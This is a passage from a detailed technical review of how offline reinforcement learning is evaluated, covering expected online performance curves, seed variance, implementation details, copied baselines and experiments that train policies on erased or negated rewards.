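Their measure, expected online performance, is the average score of the best of $b$ policies picked at random, for each $b$ up to the budget. They adapted it from a technique for reporting hyperparameter searches in language processing. Let $V$ be the score of a randomly picked policy and $F(v)$ the probability that $V$ is at most $v$. The best of $b$ policies scores at most $v$ only if all of them do, so for independent picks

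$$\Pr(\max(V_1,\dots,V_b) \le v) = F(v)^b.$$

Nobody knows $F$ exactly, but the fraction of the $N$ measured scores that are at most $v$ is an estimate of it. If the scores in ascending order are $V_{(1)}, \dots, V_{(N)}$, this fraction rises from $(i-1)/N$ to $i/N$ at the $i$-th score. The probability that the $i$-th score is the best of $b$ draws is the corresponding rise in $F^b$, which gives the estimator

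$$\hat\theta_b = \sum_{i=1}^{N} V_{(i)}\left[\left(\frac{i}{N}\right)^b - \left(\frac{i-1}{N}\right)^b\right].$$

(The formula printed in the paper has an extra factor of $1/N$. This must be a slip, since the weights already add up to 1.)

The estimate is valid if the researchers sample configurations at random from a range fixed in advance, can run $b$ of the $N$ policies, and pick those $b$ uniformly at random. One search then gives the whole curve without further training. NeoRL used a grid search, so its results meet the first condition only loosely. Kurenkov and Kolesnikov mentioned this in their 2021 workshop paper but considered the curves usable.

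The estimator also draws policies with replacement, so the same policy can come up twice, which would waste a try. Drawing without replacement avoids this and changes the weight of the $i$-th score to $\binom{i-1}{b-1}/\binom{N}{b}$. *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work* (Tang, Lee et al., 2020) proved that this version is unbiased, while drawing with replacement gives estimates that are too low on average. In one of the paper's simulations, with 25 trials per model, the bias made the weaker of two text classifiers look better at budgets of 20 to 25.

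*Expected Validation Performance and Estimation of a Random Variable's Maximum* (2021) found that drawing without replacement, though unbiased, gave more variable estimates and led to the wrong choice of model more often than drawing with replacement. It therefore recommended drawing with replacement, and Kurenkov and Kolesnikov cite this comparison as their reason for doing so.

### Behaviour cloning and CQL on Hopper

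Their main example uses NeoRL's scores for Hopper, though the paper does not state which of the nine Hopper datasets. It covers behaviour cloning, CQL and five other algorithms:

| Algorithm | B = 1 | B = 2 | B = 3 | B = 4 | B = 8 | B = 15 | B = 30 | Best found | N |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 1,794 | 2,057 | 2,179 | – | – | – | – | 2,179 | 3 |
| CQL | 1,773 | 1,954 | 2,072 | 2,161 | 2,391 | 2,603 | 2,832 | 2,832 | 30 |
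| PLAS | 1,475 | 1,833 | 1,996 | 2,096 | 2,316 | 2,507 | – | 2,507 | 15 |
| BCQ | 1,325 | 1,605 | 1,742 | 1,826 | 1,986 | – | – | 2,062 | 12 |
| CRR | 1,013 | 1,339 | 1,477 | 1,545 | 1,636 | – | – | 1,668 | 12 |
| BREMEN | 883 | 1,148 | 1,318 | 1,439 | 1,691 | – | – | 1,795 | 12 |
| MOPO | 11 | 18 | 24 | 30 | 46 | 63 | 78 | 78 | 30 |

A conventional paper would report only the best score found, which would put CQL first, 325 points ahead of PLAS and 653 ahead of behaviour cloning. But when only one policy is tried, behaviour cloning is slightly ahead. Even with four policies, CQL's expected best score of 2,161 is below the 2,179 that behaviour cloning reached with three. CQL is clearly ahead once eight policies are tried.

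CRR and BREMEN also swap ranks between budgets of four and eight policies. BREMEN is meant for settings that allow few deployments, but Kurenkov and Kolesnikov note that its designers chose its hyperparameters through an extensive search, which hides how many policies they ran online.

The behaviour cloning row is short enough to work backwards. At $B = 3$, all three policies have been tried, so the best score is 2,179. Two tries can give three different pairs of policies. The best policy is in two of them and the middle one wins the third, so

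$$\frac{2 \times 2{,}179 + m}{3} = 2{,}057,$$

and the middle score $m$ is 1,813. The average of all three scores is 1,794, which makes the lowest 1,390.

This calculation assumes drawing without replacement, and the table fits that assumption. In every row that reaches $B = N$, the last value equals the best score found. Drawing with replacement would give a lower value, because some sets of draws would miss the best policy. The table therefore cannot come from the estimator printed in the paper.

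Drawing with replacement changes the ranking at three tries. The same three scores then give behaviour cloning 1,794, 1,969 and 2,055 for one to three tries, and converting CQL's row in the same way gives about 1,773, 1,948 and 2,060. This puts CQL about 5 points ahead at three tries, whereas the published table has it 107 points behind. Drawing with replacement penalises the algorithm with the shorter search, because repeated draws are much more common among three policies than among thirty. Behaviour cloning therefore loses 124 points at three tries and CQL only 12.

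A larger problem is that behaviour cloning's results come from only three training runs. Their standard deviation is about 395, so the average of 1,794 has a standard error of about 228. Behaviour cloning's 21-point lead over CQL when only one policy is tried is therefore too small to rank the two methods.

Those three runs may all use the same configuration. *NeoRL* lists several settings for each of CQL, PLAS, BCQ and MOPO but only one for behaviour cloning, so the three policies are probably three seeds of that setting, although the table counts them as separate hyperparameter choices. Three seeds per setting would also explain the 12 policies for BCQ, which had four settings, and the 15 for PLAS, which had five. If so, behaviour cloning's rise from 1,794 to 2,179 reflects lucky seeds rather than tuning.

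Kurenkov and Kolesnikov's released code comes with instructions to average each configuration's scores over its seeds before computing the curve. Under that rule, behaviour cloning would have a single score of 1,794, and CQL would probably pass it at the second try. The table is good evidence that CQL depends on a search to do well on Hopper, but weak evidence that behaviour cloning is the better choice for someone with three or four tries.

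### Other reversals and unequal searches

The ranking also changes with the number of policies tried on the other running robots, though the number at which it changes varies with the task. In one Walker2d example, CQL leads PLAS until about nine or ten policies have been tried, and then PLAS leads. On HalfCheetah, CQL takes the lead only when more policies are tried.

Which algorithm wins sometimes depends on where a search stopped. On one dataset, BCQ's curve is above PLAS's until it ends at 13 policies, but PLAS overtakes it from the 14th policy on. If both searches had stopped at 13, BCQ would have won. In another example, MOPO beats BREMEN and CRR only because it had about twice as many tries. These comparisons come from published benchmark results, so unequal search sizes were a problem in practice.

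This also affects NeoRL's most favourable result for offline RL, that CQL beat behaviour cloning on 84% of tasks. If the numbers of policies on Hopper are typical, CQL had ten times as many chances as behaviour cloning to produce a high score. But more tries do not guarantee success. MOPO also had 30 policies on Hopper and never scored above 78 there, and it beat behaviour cloning on only about a quarter of all tasks.

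A user may care less about getting the highest score than about beating the current policy. The workshop paper found CQL "quite dominant" on the running robots at reaching that goal with the fewest tries. It used the same NeoRL scores that favour behaviour cloning on Hopper at small budgets. A hospital hoping to improve on its physicians would probably find a comparison with the current policy more useful than a ranking by highest score.

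### Finance, energy and industrial control

Kurenkov and Kolesnikov trained behaviour cloning, CQL and TD3+BC themselves in three other NeoRL simulators to compare the algorithms after equally long searches. FinRL simulates daily trading in 30 stocks, and its reward is the change in total assets. In CityLearn, the policy controls the storage of hot and chilled water in buildings to even out electricity demand. The Industrial Benchmark imitates problems such as controlling a gas turbine, and it has delayed rewards and a lot of randomness.

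They followed NeoRL's procedure for building the datasets but added no noise. They sampled up to 30 configurations per algorithm from values in earlier papers, and averaged each configuration's return over 100 test episodes and three seeds. Scores are relative to the best policy that collected the data, so 0% means matching that policy and +5% means beating it by 5%.

Behaviour cloning was competitive here too when few policies could be tried. In one case, a user would have to try about seven CQL policies to find one that beat it. The Kurenkov and Kolesnikov conference slides show an example where CQL needs more than eight tries, and another where four CQL policies are enough for an expected improvement of 5% over the existing policy. CQL was often the best choice when more policies could be tried, particularly on the Industrial Benchmark.

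The searches had the same number of trials, but CQL's was harder than behaviour cloning's. Behaviour cloning's range contains only 24 combinations of network type, learning rate and batch size. CQL's range covers eleven hyperparameters, ten of them with more than one possible value, including a policy learning rate between 0.00003 and 0.001 and a discount factor between 0.9 and 1. A discount factor of 0.9 makes little sense for a trading episode of 2,516 days, because a reward 50 steps away counts for about half a percent of its value.

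A random pick from such a range can easily be a configuration that no experienced user would choose. Kurenkov and Kolesnikov chose these ranges to imitate common practice, and their curves show what a user could expect from searching them at random. A narrower range around CQL's published defaults might have given a different result at one or two tries. Each curve depends on the search range as well as the algorithm, so readers need to know both.

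Kurenkov and Kolesnikov write in their conference abstract that behaviour cloning is "often more favorable" than offline RL algorithms within a limited budget, a stronger claim than the workshop version's description of it as a strong baseline. Some later work has restated the claim more strongly still, but the qualifiers "often" and "limited" matter. The offline algorithms frequently overtake behaviour cloning as the budget grows, so the evidence does not support a general preference for it. The evidence also comes from data produced by competent, fairly consistent policies. Such data suit imitation much better than D4RL's random datasets do, though they may be closer to what a working company or hospital would have.

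### Choosing which policies to run

All these curves assume that users pick policies at random. A better selection method would find a good policy sooner, and might help CQL more than behaviour cloning because CQL's policies vary so much. Paine and colleagues had reported encouraging results for fitted Q-evaluation (FQE) in 2020. NeoRL tried it on nine Walker2d datasets and found almost the opposite.

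For each dataset, *NeoRL* pooled hundreds of policies from all its algorithms and from different stages of training. Among policies from the second half of training, FQE's estimates had an average rank correlation of −0.005 with the actual returns. On a scale where the worst policy scores 0 and the best scores 1, the policy FQE ranked first averaged 0.09, while a random pick averaged 0.43. FQE's top-ranked policy was worse than a random pick on all nine datasets.

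The mix of candidates probably explains part of the failure. FQE tends to overestimate policies that stray from the data, as it did with D4PG, and NeoRL's pool included policies from a method that trained inside a learned model with no penalty for straying. But anyone choosing between algorithms would face such a mixed pool, so the failure is relevant to users.

Kurenkov and Kolesnikov then compared FQE with three alternatives in the finance, energy and industrial simulators. One was the temporal-difference error and another was random choice. The third, action difference, ranks policies by how closely their actions match the logged ones:

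$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{(s,a)} \big(\pi(s)-a\big)^2,$$

averaged over the $n$ entries of a validation set, with the smallest difference ranked first. This favours caution, since the policy it likes best is the one that imitates most closely.

The formula for random picks does not apply when a method chooses the policies, so Kurenkov and Kolesnikov repeated the search and selection several times and averaged the best score at each budget, which takes much more computing. No method was best everywhere, and the ranking again changed with the budget. Action difference often did reasonably well on CityLearn and the Industrial Benchmark. Random choice was sometimes as good as anything else, especially at small budgets, and even the temporal-difference error did well in some cases. The results varied so much between runs that the workshop paper called most of the curves hardly distinguishable.

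They also showed why rank correlation, one of the two main measures in Paine and colleagues' study, can mislead a user who can try only a few policies. If a method ranks ten policies correctly except that it reverses the top five, its correlation with the true order is 0.76, but its first choice is only the fifth-best policy. A method that gets the top two right and reverses the other eight has a correlation of −0.02, yet a user with a single try would get the best policy. Plotting the result for each number of policies tried shows this difference, which a single correlation does not.

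Selecting policies using logged data has remained hard. *When is Offline Policy Selection Sample Efficient for Reinforcement Learning?* (Liu, Nagarajan and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates the same difficulty on Atari data.

### What counting policies leaves out

Expected online performance takes little extra work to report because it reuses scores from a search that researchers have already run. *CORL* (Tarasov, Nikulin and colleagues, 2022), which presents a library of offline RL code and shares two authors with the original paper, suggests the metric as one use for the library's released results. It is clearly better than reporting only the best score, but it measures the budget in whole policies, which can make a small budget look much less demanding than it is.

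NeoRL's team ran each policy for 1,000 episodes, about ten times as many as the 99 in the smallest training datasets. At that rate, a budget of eight policies means 8,000 episodes. In the finance, energy and industrial experiments, one unit of the budget is a configuration averaged over three seeds, which means three trained policies and 300 episodes. Kurenkov and Kolesnikov considered counting episodes or time steps, but chose to count policies so that researchers could decide how much testing a reliable score needs. Later work counts episodes.

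The curves also assume that users recognise the best policy once they have tried it. With 1,000 episodes per policy, they usually will. A hospital that tried four policies on ten patients each might well keep the wrong one, and its result would then fall below the curve. Extra tries help less when each is noisy, so noise could change where two algorithms' curves cross. An experimenter could also stop testing a bad policy early and use the remaining episodes on better ones, but a budget counted in whole policies does not represent this.

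Finally, the measure counts only the best policy a user finds. Kurenkov and Kolesnikov acknowledge that this limits its use in areas where failures are dangerous, such as healthcare and autonomous driving. If a hospital finds a good treatment policy on its eighth try, the expected maximum is the same whether the other seven policies were slightly worse than the physicians or killed patients.

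## 2021 to 2023: random seeds, code details and copied baselines

Behaviour cloning's narrow lead over CQL on Hopper was based on only three training runs. Researchers in online reinforcement learning already knew that averages of so few runs are unreliable, and that two implementations of the same algorithm can score very differently. Both problems also affect offline RL, and they are harder to notice when a paper copies its baseline scores from earlier papers instead of rerunning the baselines.

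### Ten identical runs and three versions of the code

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017) trained TRPO, an online algorithm, ten times on HalfCheetah, changing only the seed. They split the runs into two groups of five and averaged each group. The two learning curves looked like those of different algorithms, and a t-test gave a p-value of 0.0016.

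Both groups came from the same distribution, so a sound test should give a p-value that low for only about one random split in 600. The experiment therefore shows that an average of five runs can mislead badly, but not how often it does. Small samples were normal at the time. Of the seven papers whose run counts Henderson and colleagues list, four used three to five runs, one used between three and nine, and two reported only their best few, which raises an algorithm's score even if the algorithm is no better.

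TRPO, run from three public codebases with nominally the same settings, had average returns of 1,939, 834 and 205 on HalfCheetah. DDPG, another online algorithm, scored 4,198, 2,771 and 1,573 in three codebases. The programs differed in details that papers often leave out, such as the optimiser that trains the value function. A new method could appear to beat TRPO by a thousand points on this task because its designers compared it with a weaker implementation.

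### An interval for five seeds

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021) proposed better ways to report small numbers of runs, including interval estimates and the interquartile mean. They accepted that most groups lack the computing power for many runs. Studies typically used 3 to 10, and five runs on each of the 50 or so standard Atari games take more than 1,000 days of GPU time.

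Suppose an algorithm is run with five seeds on one dataset and gets normalised scores of 20, 70, 72, 76 and 82. The mean is 64, although four of the five runs scored at least 70.

An interval estimate indicates how far 64 might be from the average over many more seeds. The bootstrap, a common way to compute one, treats the five scores as the whole population, draws five at random with replacement, and takes their mean. One draw might be 70, 70, 76, 82 and 82, with a mean of 76. Another might include the failed run twice and have a mean of 54. After thousands of draws, the middle 95% of the means form the interval, which here runs from about 41 to 78. Another algorithm's mean of 72 would fall well inside it, so these runs could not show which of the two is better.

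The interquartile mean discards the lowest and highest quarters of the scores and averages the rest. A quarter of five is 1.25, so the simplest approach is to round down and drop one score at each end. That leaves 70, 72 and 76, which average 72.7. The failed run no longer lowers the average, but five seeds still give an imprecise estimate. The bootstrap interval runs from about 37 to 80, because about a quarter of the draws contain the failed run at least twice.

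Agarwal and colleagues designed these tools mainly for whole benchmarks. Five seeds on each of nine datasets give 45 scores. The interquartile mean drops the 11 lowest and 11 highest and averages the rest. To compute a confidence interval, a stratified bootstrap repeatedly redraws five scores within each dataset. On a benchmark of 26 Atari games, they found that these intervals were about right with ten runs per game and too narrow with three.

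They then recomputed published comparisons in online RL. On six tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, most algorithms did not consistently rank above the ones they were reported to beat.

Later work gives more reason to doubt intervals from a few runs. *Position* (2024), a critique of benchmarking in reinforcement learning, found that bootstrap intervals are trustworthy only with at least 100 seeds per algorithm and environment. In *CRAX* (2026), a benchmark for online RL with safety constraints, the average interval narrowed from about 90% with two seeds to 40% with three and 22% with five. But on two tasks the interval was wider with 20 seeds than with three, because the three runs happened to give similar results.

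An interval for the mean also does not describe the risk of a single run. The interval shrinks as runs accumulate, while a one-in-five failure rate stays the same. Tanaka and Mahmood (2026), in *Performance Variation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an online algorithm 100 times on a pendulum task. About 30% of the runs failed, and they fell outside even a range of one standard deviation around the mean.

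A bad training run harms nobody in offline RL, so Tanaka and Mahmood consider this variation less important there. But an offline user cannot tell which run failed until somebody tries the policy. A hospital that trains one policy and deploys it would face the full one-in-five risk from the example, and the interquartile mean of 72.7 would not reveal it.

### How much offline results vary

Fujimoto and Gu found that a finished offline policy can do far worse in one test episode than its average, and that scores can still swing between checkpoints near the end of training. They suspect that episodes vary because small differences carry the policy into states that the log does not cover. Random action choices do not explain this variation, since TD3+BC always takes the same action in the same state.

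Four seeds can be enough for one dataset and far too few for another in the same table, because scores vary much more between seeds on some datasets than on others. When Tarasov and colleagues ran their tuned version of TD3+BC with ten seeds, the standard deviation across seeds was 0.9 points on HalfCheetah's medium dataset and 31.7 on Hopper's medium-replay dataset, where the average score was 55.1. The standard error of that Hopper average is 10 points, and it would be about 16 with four seeds.

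*Beyond Success Rates* (2026) studied offline methods that learn to reach specified goals and concluded that seed noise did not drive the main differences it observed between them. Average seed variances were 0.001 to 0.006, equivalent to standard deviations of roughly 3 to 8 percentage points in success rate. However, these averages cover all configurations, and for two of the four methods, the more successful configurations often varied more across seeds. The noise could therefore be larger among the results that a paper would choose to report.

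Three papers from 2026 suggest that seed counts have changed little since 2017, though they are not a survey. *Flow Matching for Offline Reinforcement Learning with Discrete Actions* reports its main results over five seeds, *ACSAC* over four per task, and *DaCe-DT* over three fixed seeds. These counts fall within the range that Henderson and colleagues found. *ACSAC* also reports repeat tests with eight seeds. None of the offline averages it lists moved by more than one point, so four seeds were probably enough for those averages.

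Fixing the random seeds, as *DaCe-DT* does, helps others reproduce the numbers. Agarwal and colleagues point out that fixed seeds do not show whether the algorithm would do as well with different ones, and that some sets of seeds may favour some algorithms over others.

### How much of a gain comes from details

The changes that Fujimoto and Gu removed from CQL and Fisher-BRC look minor. CQL used three hidden layers where its parent algorithm used two, and trained the policy by imitation alone for the first 40,000 steps. During tests, it sampled ten actions and took the one with the highest estimated value. Fisher-BRC added a constant bonus of 5 to every reward. *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs* (Omi, Bae and colleagues, 2026) describes a broader test of this kind from *Improving and Benchmarking Offline Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2023). The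 2023 paper varied 20 low-level choices in CQL, CRR and the widely used offline algorithm IQL, and found that many reported gains came from these choices rather than the central algorithm.

Tarasov and colleagues instead built ReBRAC by adding details to TD3+BC that had become common since its publication. TD3+BC was by then a standard baseline that most new algorithms were reported to beat. ReBRAC has a third hidden layer, and it uses layer normalisation in the value network, which rescales the signals between layers and helps stop value estimates from exploding on unfamiliar actions. For the running robots, it trains on larger batches of data.

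For the mazes, ReBRAC raises the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.999. The only reward in a maze comes at the goal, up to 1,000 steps away. Over 1,000 steps, a factor of 0.99 shrinks a reward to about 0.00004 of its value, while 0.999 preserves more than a third. ReBRAC also penalises unfamiliar actions in both the value function and the policy, with a separate weight for each.

They then switched the additions off one at a time, and also added some of them singly to TD3+BC. The scores are averages over four seeds that they had not used for tuning:

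| Version | Running robots | Mazes | Robot hand | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TD3+BC, original settings | 63.4 | 18.5 | 52.3 | 52.2 |
| TD3+BC, tuned weight | 71.8 | 27.9 | 53.5 | 58.3 |
| TD3+BC with layer normalisation | 71.4 | 35.6 | 55.6 | 60.2 |
| TD3+BC with an extra layer | 71.2 | 44.1 | 56.4 | 61.9 |
| TD3+BC with larger batches | 14.4 | 0.0 | 1.6 | 7.9 |
| ReBRAC | 80.6 | 75.3 | 58.0 | 72.2 |
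| ReBRAC without layer normalisation | 59.2 | 0.0 | 25.1 | 38.0 |
| ReBRAC without the extra layer | 78.5 | 18.1 | 59.0 | 61.9 |
| ReBRAC without the higher discount factor | – | 21.0 | – | – |
| ReBRAC without the value penalty | 81.1 | 72.2 | 56.9 | 71.5 |

ReBRAC scores 20 points more than the original TD3+BC. Tuning TD3+BC's weight closes 6.1 points of that gap. The separate penalty in the value function is the addition that most resembles a new algorithm, but it contributes only 0.7 points, while an ordinary extra layer contributes 10.3.

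The details depend on one another, so their contributions cannot be added up. On the mazes, removing the extra layer, the layer normalisation or the higher discount factor cuts ReBRAC's score from 75.3 to 21 or less. Larger batches help ReBRAC on the running robots but ruin plain TD3+BC. A paper that introduced a new objective together with all these details could easily credit the objective with the whole gain, particularly if its baseline was TD3+BC as published in 2021.

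Tarasov and colleagues tuned ReBRAC separately for each dataset. For the running robots and the robot hand, they considered four weights for the policy penalty and five for the value penalty, which gave 20 combinations, compared with five settings for TD3+BC. For the mazes, they also searched over learning rates. The published range for the value penalty on the mazes stops at 0.001, but two of the six chosen values are 0.002, so readers cannot tell exactly how many configurations the team tried.

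The larger search does not explain most of ReBRAC's lead over TD3+BC. If a user tries five randomly chosen policies from each method, the expected best score on the running robots is 74.8 for ReBRAC and 67.8 for TD3+BC, and on the mazes it is 78.3 and 15.5. IQL is closer to ReBRAC. With a single try, IQL scores higher on the running robots (65.0 to 62.0) and the robot hand (53.1 to 44.1), and ReBRAC leads in all three domains only when the user can try more than two policies.

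Access to the simulator still matters for choosing implementation details. Larger batches help ReBRAC on the running-robot tasks but lower its maze score from 75.3 to 41.0, and researchers had to run tests to find this out.

### Scores copied from earlier papers

Papers that introduce new offline RL methods typically copy their baselines' scores from earlier publications, which Jackson and colleagues say carries existing problems forward. A copied score depends on how thoroughly the earlier researchers tuned the algorithm, which implementation and dataset version they used, and how they turned their evaluations into one number, but the new paper's results table usually shows none of this.

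A different version of the dataset can by itself change a score by tens of points. Fujimoto and Gu ran TD3+BC with the same settings on the original release of the D4RL data (v0) and on a later one (v2). Its score rose from 25.2 to 81.8 on Walker2d's medium-replay dataset and fell from 99.5 to 59.3 on Hopper's medium dataset. If a new method only matched TD3+BC on v2 but was compared with scores copied from v0, it would seem almost 57 points better on the first dataset and 40 points worse on the second.

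The maze results have a similar problem. Tarasov and colleagues obtained an average of 18.5 for TD3+BC with its original weight, compared with 27.3 in the original paper. They used newer data and note that the v0 maze datasets had many faults.

The simulator used for evaluation can also differ from the one that produced the dataset. *Minari* (2026), which presents a library of offline datasets, warns that a changed time limit or a different simulator version is enough to make scores incomparable, and that users cannot detect the mismatch from the logged data alone. The library therefore stores a specification from which users can rebuild the original environment.

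Changing the scoring rule can reverse a comparison. CURL, an online algorithm for Atari games, appeared to beat an older one called DER, but its researchers had scored CURL with a rule that takes a maximum over evaluations. When Agarwal and colleagues scored DER the same way, it scored far above CURL's published result. The usual end-of-training scores also strongly favoured DER.

Copying published baseline scores can also put a new method at a disadvantage. Fujimoto and Gu found that CQL's released code scored lower than the CQL paper reported, and that the code's default hyperparameters differed from those in the paper and performed poorly. A researcher who copies the published scores therefore compares the new method with higher CQL scores than the released code produces.

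Tarasov and colleagues ran and tuned TD3+BC and IQL themselves but took CQL's scores from three other papers, one for each domain. They warn that such scores might be lower under their own protocol, so their comparison with TD3+BC is much more reliable than their comparison with CQL, although both appear in the same tables.

Omi and colleagues trained more than 160,000 policies with ten algorithms on 114 datasets, using nearly a million GPU-hours. On 49 of the datasets, they compared their tuned versions of the algorithms with the original programs, which they ran with the recommended hyperparameters or the closest available ones. Tuning raised the scores substantially and changed how the algorithms ranked. For example, IQL overtook BCQ on the interquartile mean. Behaviour cloning, which often sits near the bottom of earlier leaderboards, became considerably more competitive.

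These scores depend on tuning in the simulator, so they do not show how the methods would rank in a hospital. They show that an old baseline's low score may mostly reflect how little anyone tuned it. The resources the study required also explain why researchers keep copying baseline scores from earlier papers.

Shared reimplementations remove many of the code differences with less work, but not the tuning differences. Someone also still has to check the code. For example, a 2026 replication of the offline method FairDICE uncovered a coding error.

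### Choosing on some seeds and reporting on others

Held-out seeds deal with one part of the tuning problem. A researcher trains every configuration on one group of seeds, picks the one with the best average, retrains it from scratch on new seeds, and reports only the scores from the new seeds.

In 2021, Fujimoto and Gu chose TD3+BC's weight using a single seed that they left out of their reported results. Tarasov and colleagues used four seeds for tuning and ten for reporting on D4RL, but only two and five on tasks in which the policy sees camera images. On D4RL, they reported the final checkpoint instead of the best one.

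The method adds little computation because only the winning configuration needs new runs. With 20 configurations and four tuning seeds, the search takes 80 training runs, and ten more for reporting increase the total by an eighth. More tuning seeds improve the choice of configuration, and the interval around the final score narrows with more reporting seeds.

*RLDISCOVER* (2026) gives an idea of how much the scores of selected algorithms can fall on retesting. It uses a language model to invent variants of online RL algorithms and keeps the best of many candidates. In independent tests on nine tasks, the winners' scores fell on seven, by at most 0.071 on the study's fitness scale, and rose slightly on the other two.

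A new test can also use too few seeds. On MountainCar, where runs of the winning program either reach the goal or fail completely, three seeds gave an average return of −178.6 and ten gave −144.9. Two of the first three runs had failed, compared with two of the later ten. If the true failure rate were one in five, about one in ten sets of three seeds would contain at least two failures.

The reporting seeds also have to stay out of the search. If a researcher sees a disappointing score, changes the algorithm and tests it on the same ten seeds again, those seeds have become tuning seeds. If a table compares one method's held-out scores with another's scores copied from a search, the second method has an advantage because its scores were selected partly for favorable noise.

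Even when researchers follow the procedure strictly, it removes only the noise effect. In the earlier invented example with 20 configurations, it removes 4.2 points and leaves the 16.7 points of the access effect, however many new seeds they use.

New seeds also leave the logged data unchanged. In *Flow Matching for Offline Reinforcement Learning with Discrete Actions*, as is usual on fixed benchmarks, each seed changes only the randomness of training and testing. The spread between seeds therefore does not show how much results would vary with a different log of the same size. A hospital that retrained its policy on next year's records would face that additional variation, even with the same configuration.

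## 2021 to 2023: datasets on which wrong rewards train good policies

Fresh seeds and well-tuned baselines make a score a better measure of a policy's performance, but they don't show why the policy performs well. On many D4RL datasets, offline algorithms produce good policies even after researchers erase or reverse the rewards, which are supposed to define the task.

### Replacing every reward with a constant

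Shin, Brown and Dragan (2021), in *Offline Preference-Based Apprenticeship Learning*, found this while working on preference-based reinforcement learning (PbRL), in which a person compares pairs of recorded behaviours and a program infers a reward function from the answers. To test such a method, they needed tasks where a good reward function leads to a better policy than a useless one, so they replaced every reward in a dataset with zero, or with the dataset's average reward, and trained as before. The journal version, *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Shin, Dragan and Brown, 2023), reports the same scores with a revised summary measure.

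The main results come from advantage-weighted regression (AWR), which imitates the logged actions but gives more weight to those that led to higher returns than expected. For each of 17 datasets, Shin and colleagues averaged three seeds and computed

$$\text{degradation} = 100\% \times \frac{\max\big(T - \max(A, Z, R),\ 0\big)}{T - \min(A, Z, R)}.$$

Here $T$ is the return after training with the true rewards, $A$ with the average reward and $Z$ with zero rewards, and $R$ is the return of a random policy. A degradation of 0% means that training with the true rewards did no better than the best of the three alternatives.

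In the maze2d-medium task, a ball has to reach a goal in a maze, and the log shows it travelling to randomly chosen places. Training with the true rewards gave a score of 134.6. The average reward gave 30.5, zero rewards gave 34.5, and a random policy scored 44.8. The degradation is

$$\frac{134.6 - 44.8}{134.6 - 30.5} = 86.3\%.$$

Without rewards, nothing in this log indicates which of the many destinations matters. The result for HalfCheetah's medium-replay dataset is very different. The true rewards gave a return of 4,138.2, the average reward 3,934.7, zero rewards 3,830.2 and a random policy −285.8, so the degradation is

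$$\frac{4{,}138.2 - 3{,}934.7}{4{,}138.2 + 285.8} = 4.6\%.$$

An algorithm that received no information about running still produced a policy with 95% of the return. On four of the five Hopper datasets, training on the average reward gave a slightly higher return than training on the true rewards.

Shin and colleagues explain part of this through imitation. With zero rewards, AWR gives every logged action the same weight, which makes it identical to behaviour cloning, and cloning is enough to train a good policy if the log comes from an expert. If every reward is the same positive constant, longer episodes have higher returns, so AWR gives more weight to the actions in them. This can improve on plain imitation when longer episodes are also better ones, for example if recordings of a robot stop when it falls over.

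To test their own method, they kept the five datasets with the highest degradation. Which datasets pass the cut-off depends heavily on the formula for degradation. In 2021 they divided by the size of $T$ alone, which gave 539.1% for HalfCheetah's random dataset because $T$ was only 11.0. The 2023 formula gives 20.0% for the same scores, right at the new 20% threshold.

### One dataset, different algorithms

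AWR's poor performance makes some of these results hard to interpret. On HalfCheetah's expert dataset, it reached a return of 467.8 with the true rewards, a normalised score of about 6. Behaviour cloning can score above 90 on this kind of data. AWR with zero rewards should match behaviour cloning, but it reached only 493.1, so the training probably went wrong. A degradation of zero shows little about a dataset when every version of the policy performs badly. With only three seeds, small differences between the versions could also be noise.

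Shin and colleagues repeated the test with BCQ, BEAR and CQL. On HalfCheetah's medium-replay dataset, CQL had a return of 5,602.9 with the true rewards, 1,145.4 with the average reward and −512.2 with zero rewards. The 2023 formula gives a degradation of 72.9%, compared with 4.6% for AWR. The paper lists 79.6% for CQL because its appendix still uses the older formula. Whether the rewards matter therefore depends on the algorithm as well as the dataset. A list of suitable test datasets chosen using CQL would have included this one.

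### Training on the opposite of the task

Li, Misra and colleagues (2023), in *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, found the same effect and learned of the earlier work only after submitting their paper. They tested ATAC and PSPI, two algorithms with proven guarantees based on pessimism, along with IQL, CQL and the decision transformer, which predicts actions from the return a user asks for. They trained each algorithm separately with the true rewards, zero rewards, random rewards between 0 and 1, and the true rewards negated. Hopper normally rewards staying upright and moving forward, so the negated version penalises both.

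Every final score averages ten seeds with 50 episodes each. These are the normalised scores for ATAC, with behaviour cloning for comparison:

| Dataset | Behaviour cloning | True rewards | Zero | Random | Negated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, random | 3.6 | 5.6 | 22.6 | 18.4 | 30.5 |
| Hopper, medium | 53.3 | 84.8 | 94.0 | 92.3 | 91.5 |
| Hopper, medium-replay | 26.7 | 101.5 | 65.7 | 77.2 | 48.1 |
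| Walker2d, medium | 68.1 | 86.8 | 76.6 | 76.8 | 72.7 |
| HalfCheetah, medium | 42.2 | 51.2 | 43.1 | 43.0 | 41.4 |
| HalfCheetah, medium-expert | 67.9 | 91.5 | 46.4 | 44.9 | 41.0 |
| HalfCheetah, expert | 92.9 | 94.0 | 92.4 | 92.4 | 93.1 |

On Hopper's medium dataset, the policies trained on the three wrong rewards all scored higher than the one trained on the true reward. They also scored nearly 40 points higher than behaviour cloning, which imitation cannot explain. The policy trained on zero rewards stayed upright for an average of 999.7 of the 1,000 possible steps, compared with 808.4 for ATAC with the true rewards and 540.5 for behaviour cloning.

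### Why staying in the data can be enough

The explanation that Li and colleagues give has two parts. The first is pessimism. A pessimistic algorithm assigns low values to anything the log does not cover, and these low values spread back to the earlier actions that lead there. In effect, it solves a constrained problem,

$$\max_\pi\ V_{\tilde r}(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad V_c(\pi) \le 0,$$

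where $V_{\tilde r}$ is the discounted return under whatever rewards the dataset contains. The cost $c$ is 1 for any state and action outside the data and 0 for the rest, so the constraint requires the policy never to leave the data. Li and colleagues call the resulting tendency a survival instinct. It applies to the whole episode, whereas behaviour cloning simply copies the logged actions, including those that came just before a fall.

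An invented example shows why even a negated reward may fail to overcome this tendency. Suppose every step within the data earns −1, the algorithm assigns a value of −$P$ to leaving the data, and the discount factor is 0.99. A policy that leaves after $k$ steps then has an estimated value of

$$-100 + 0.99^k\,(100 - P).$$

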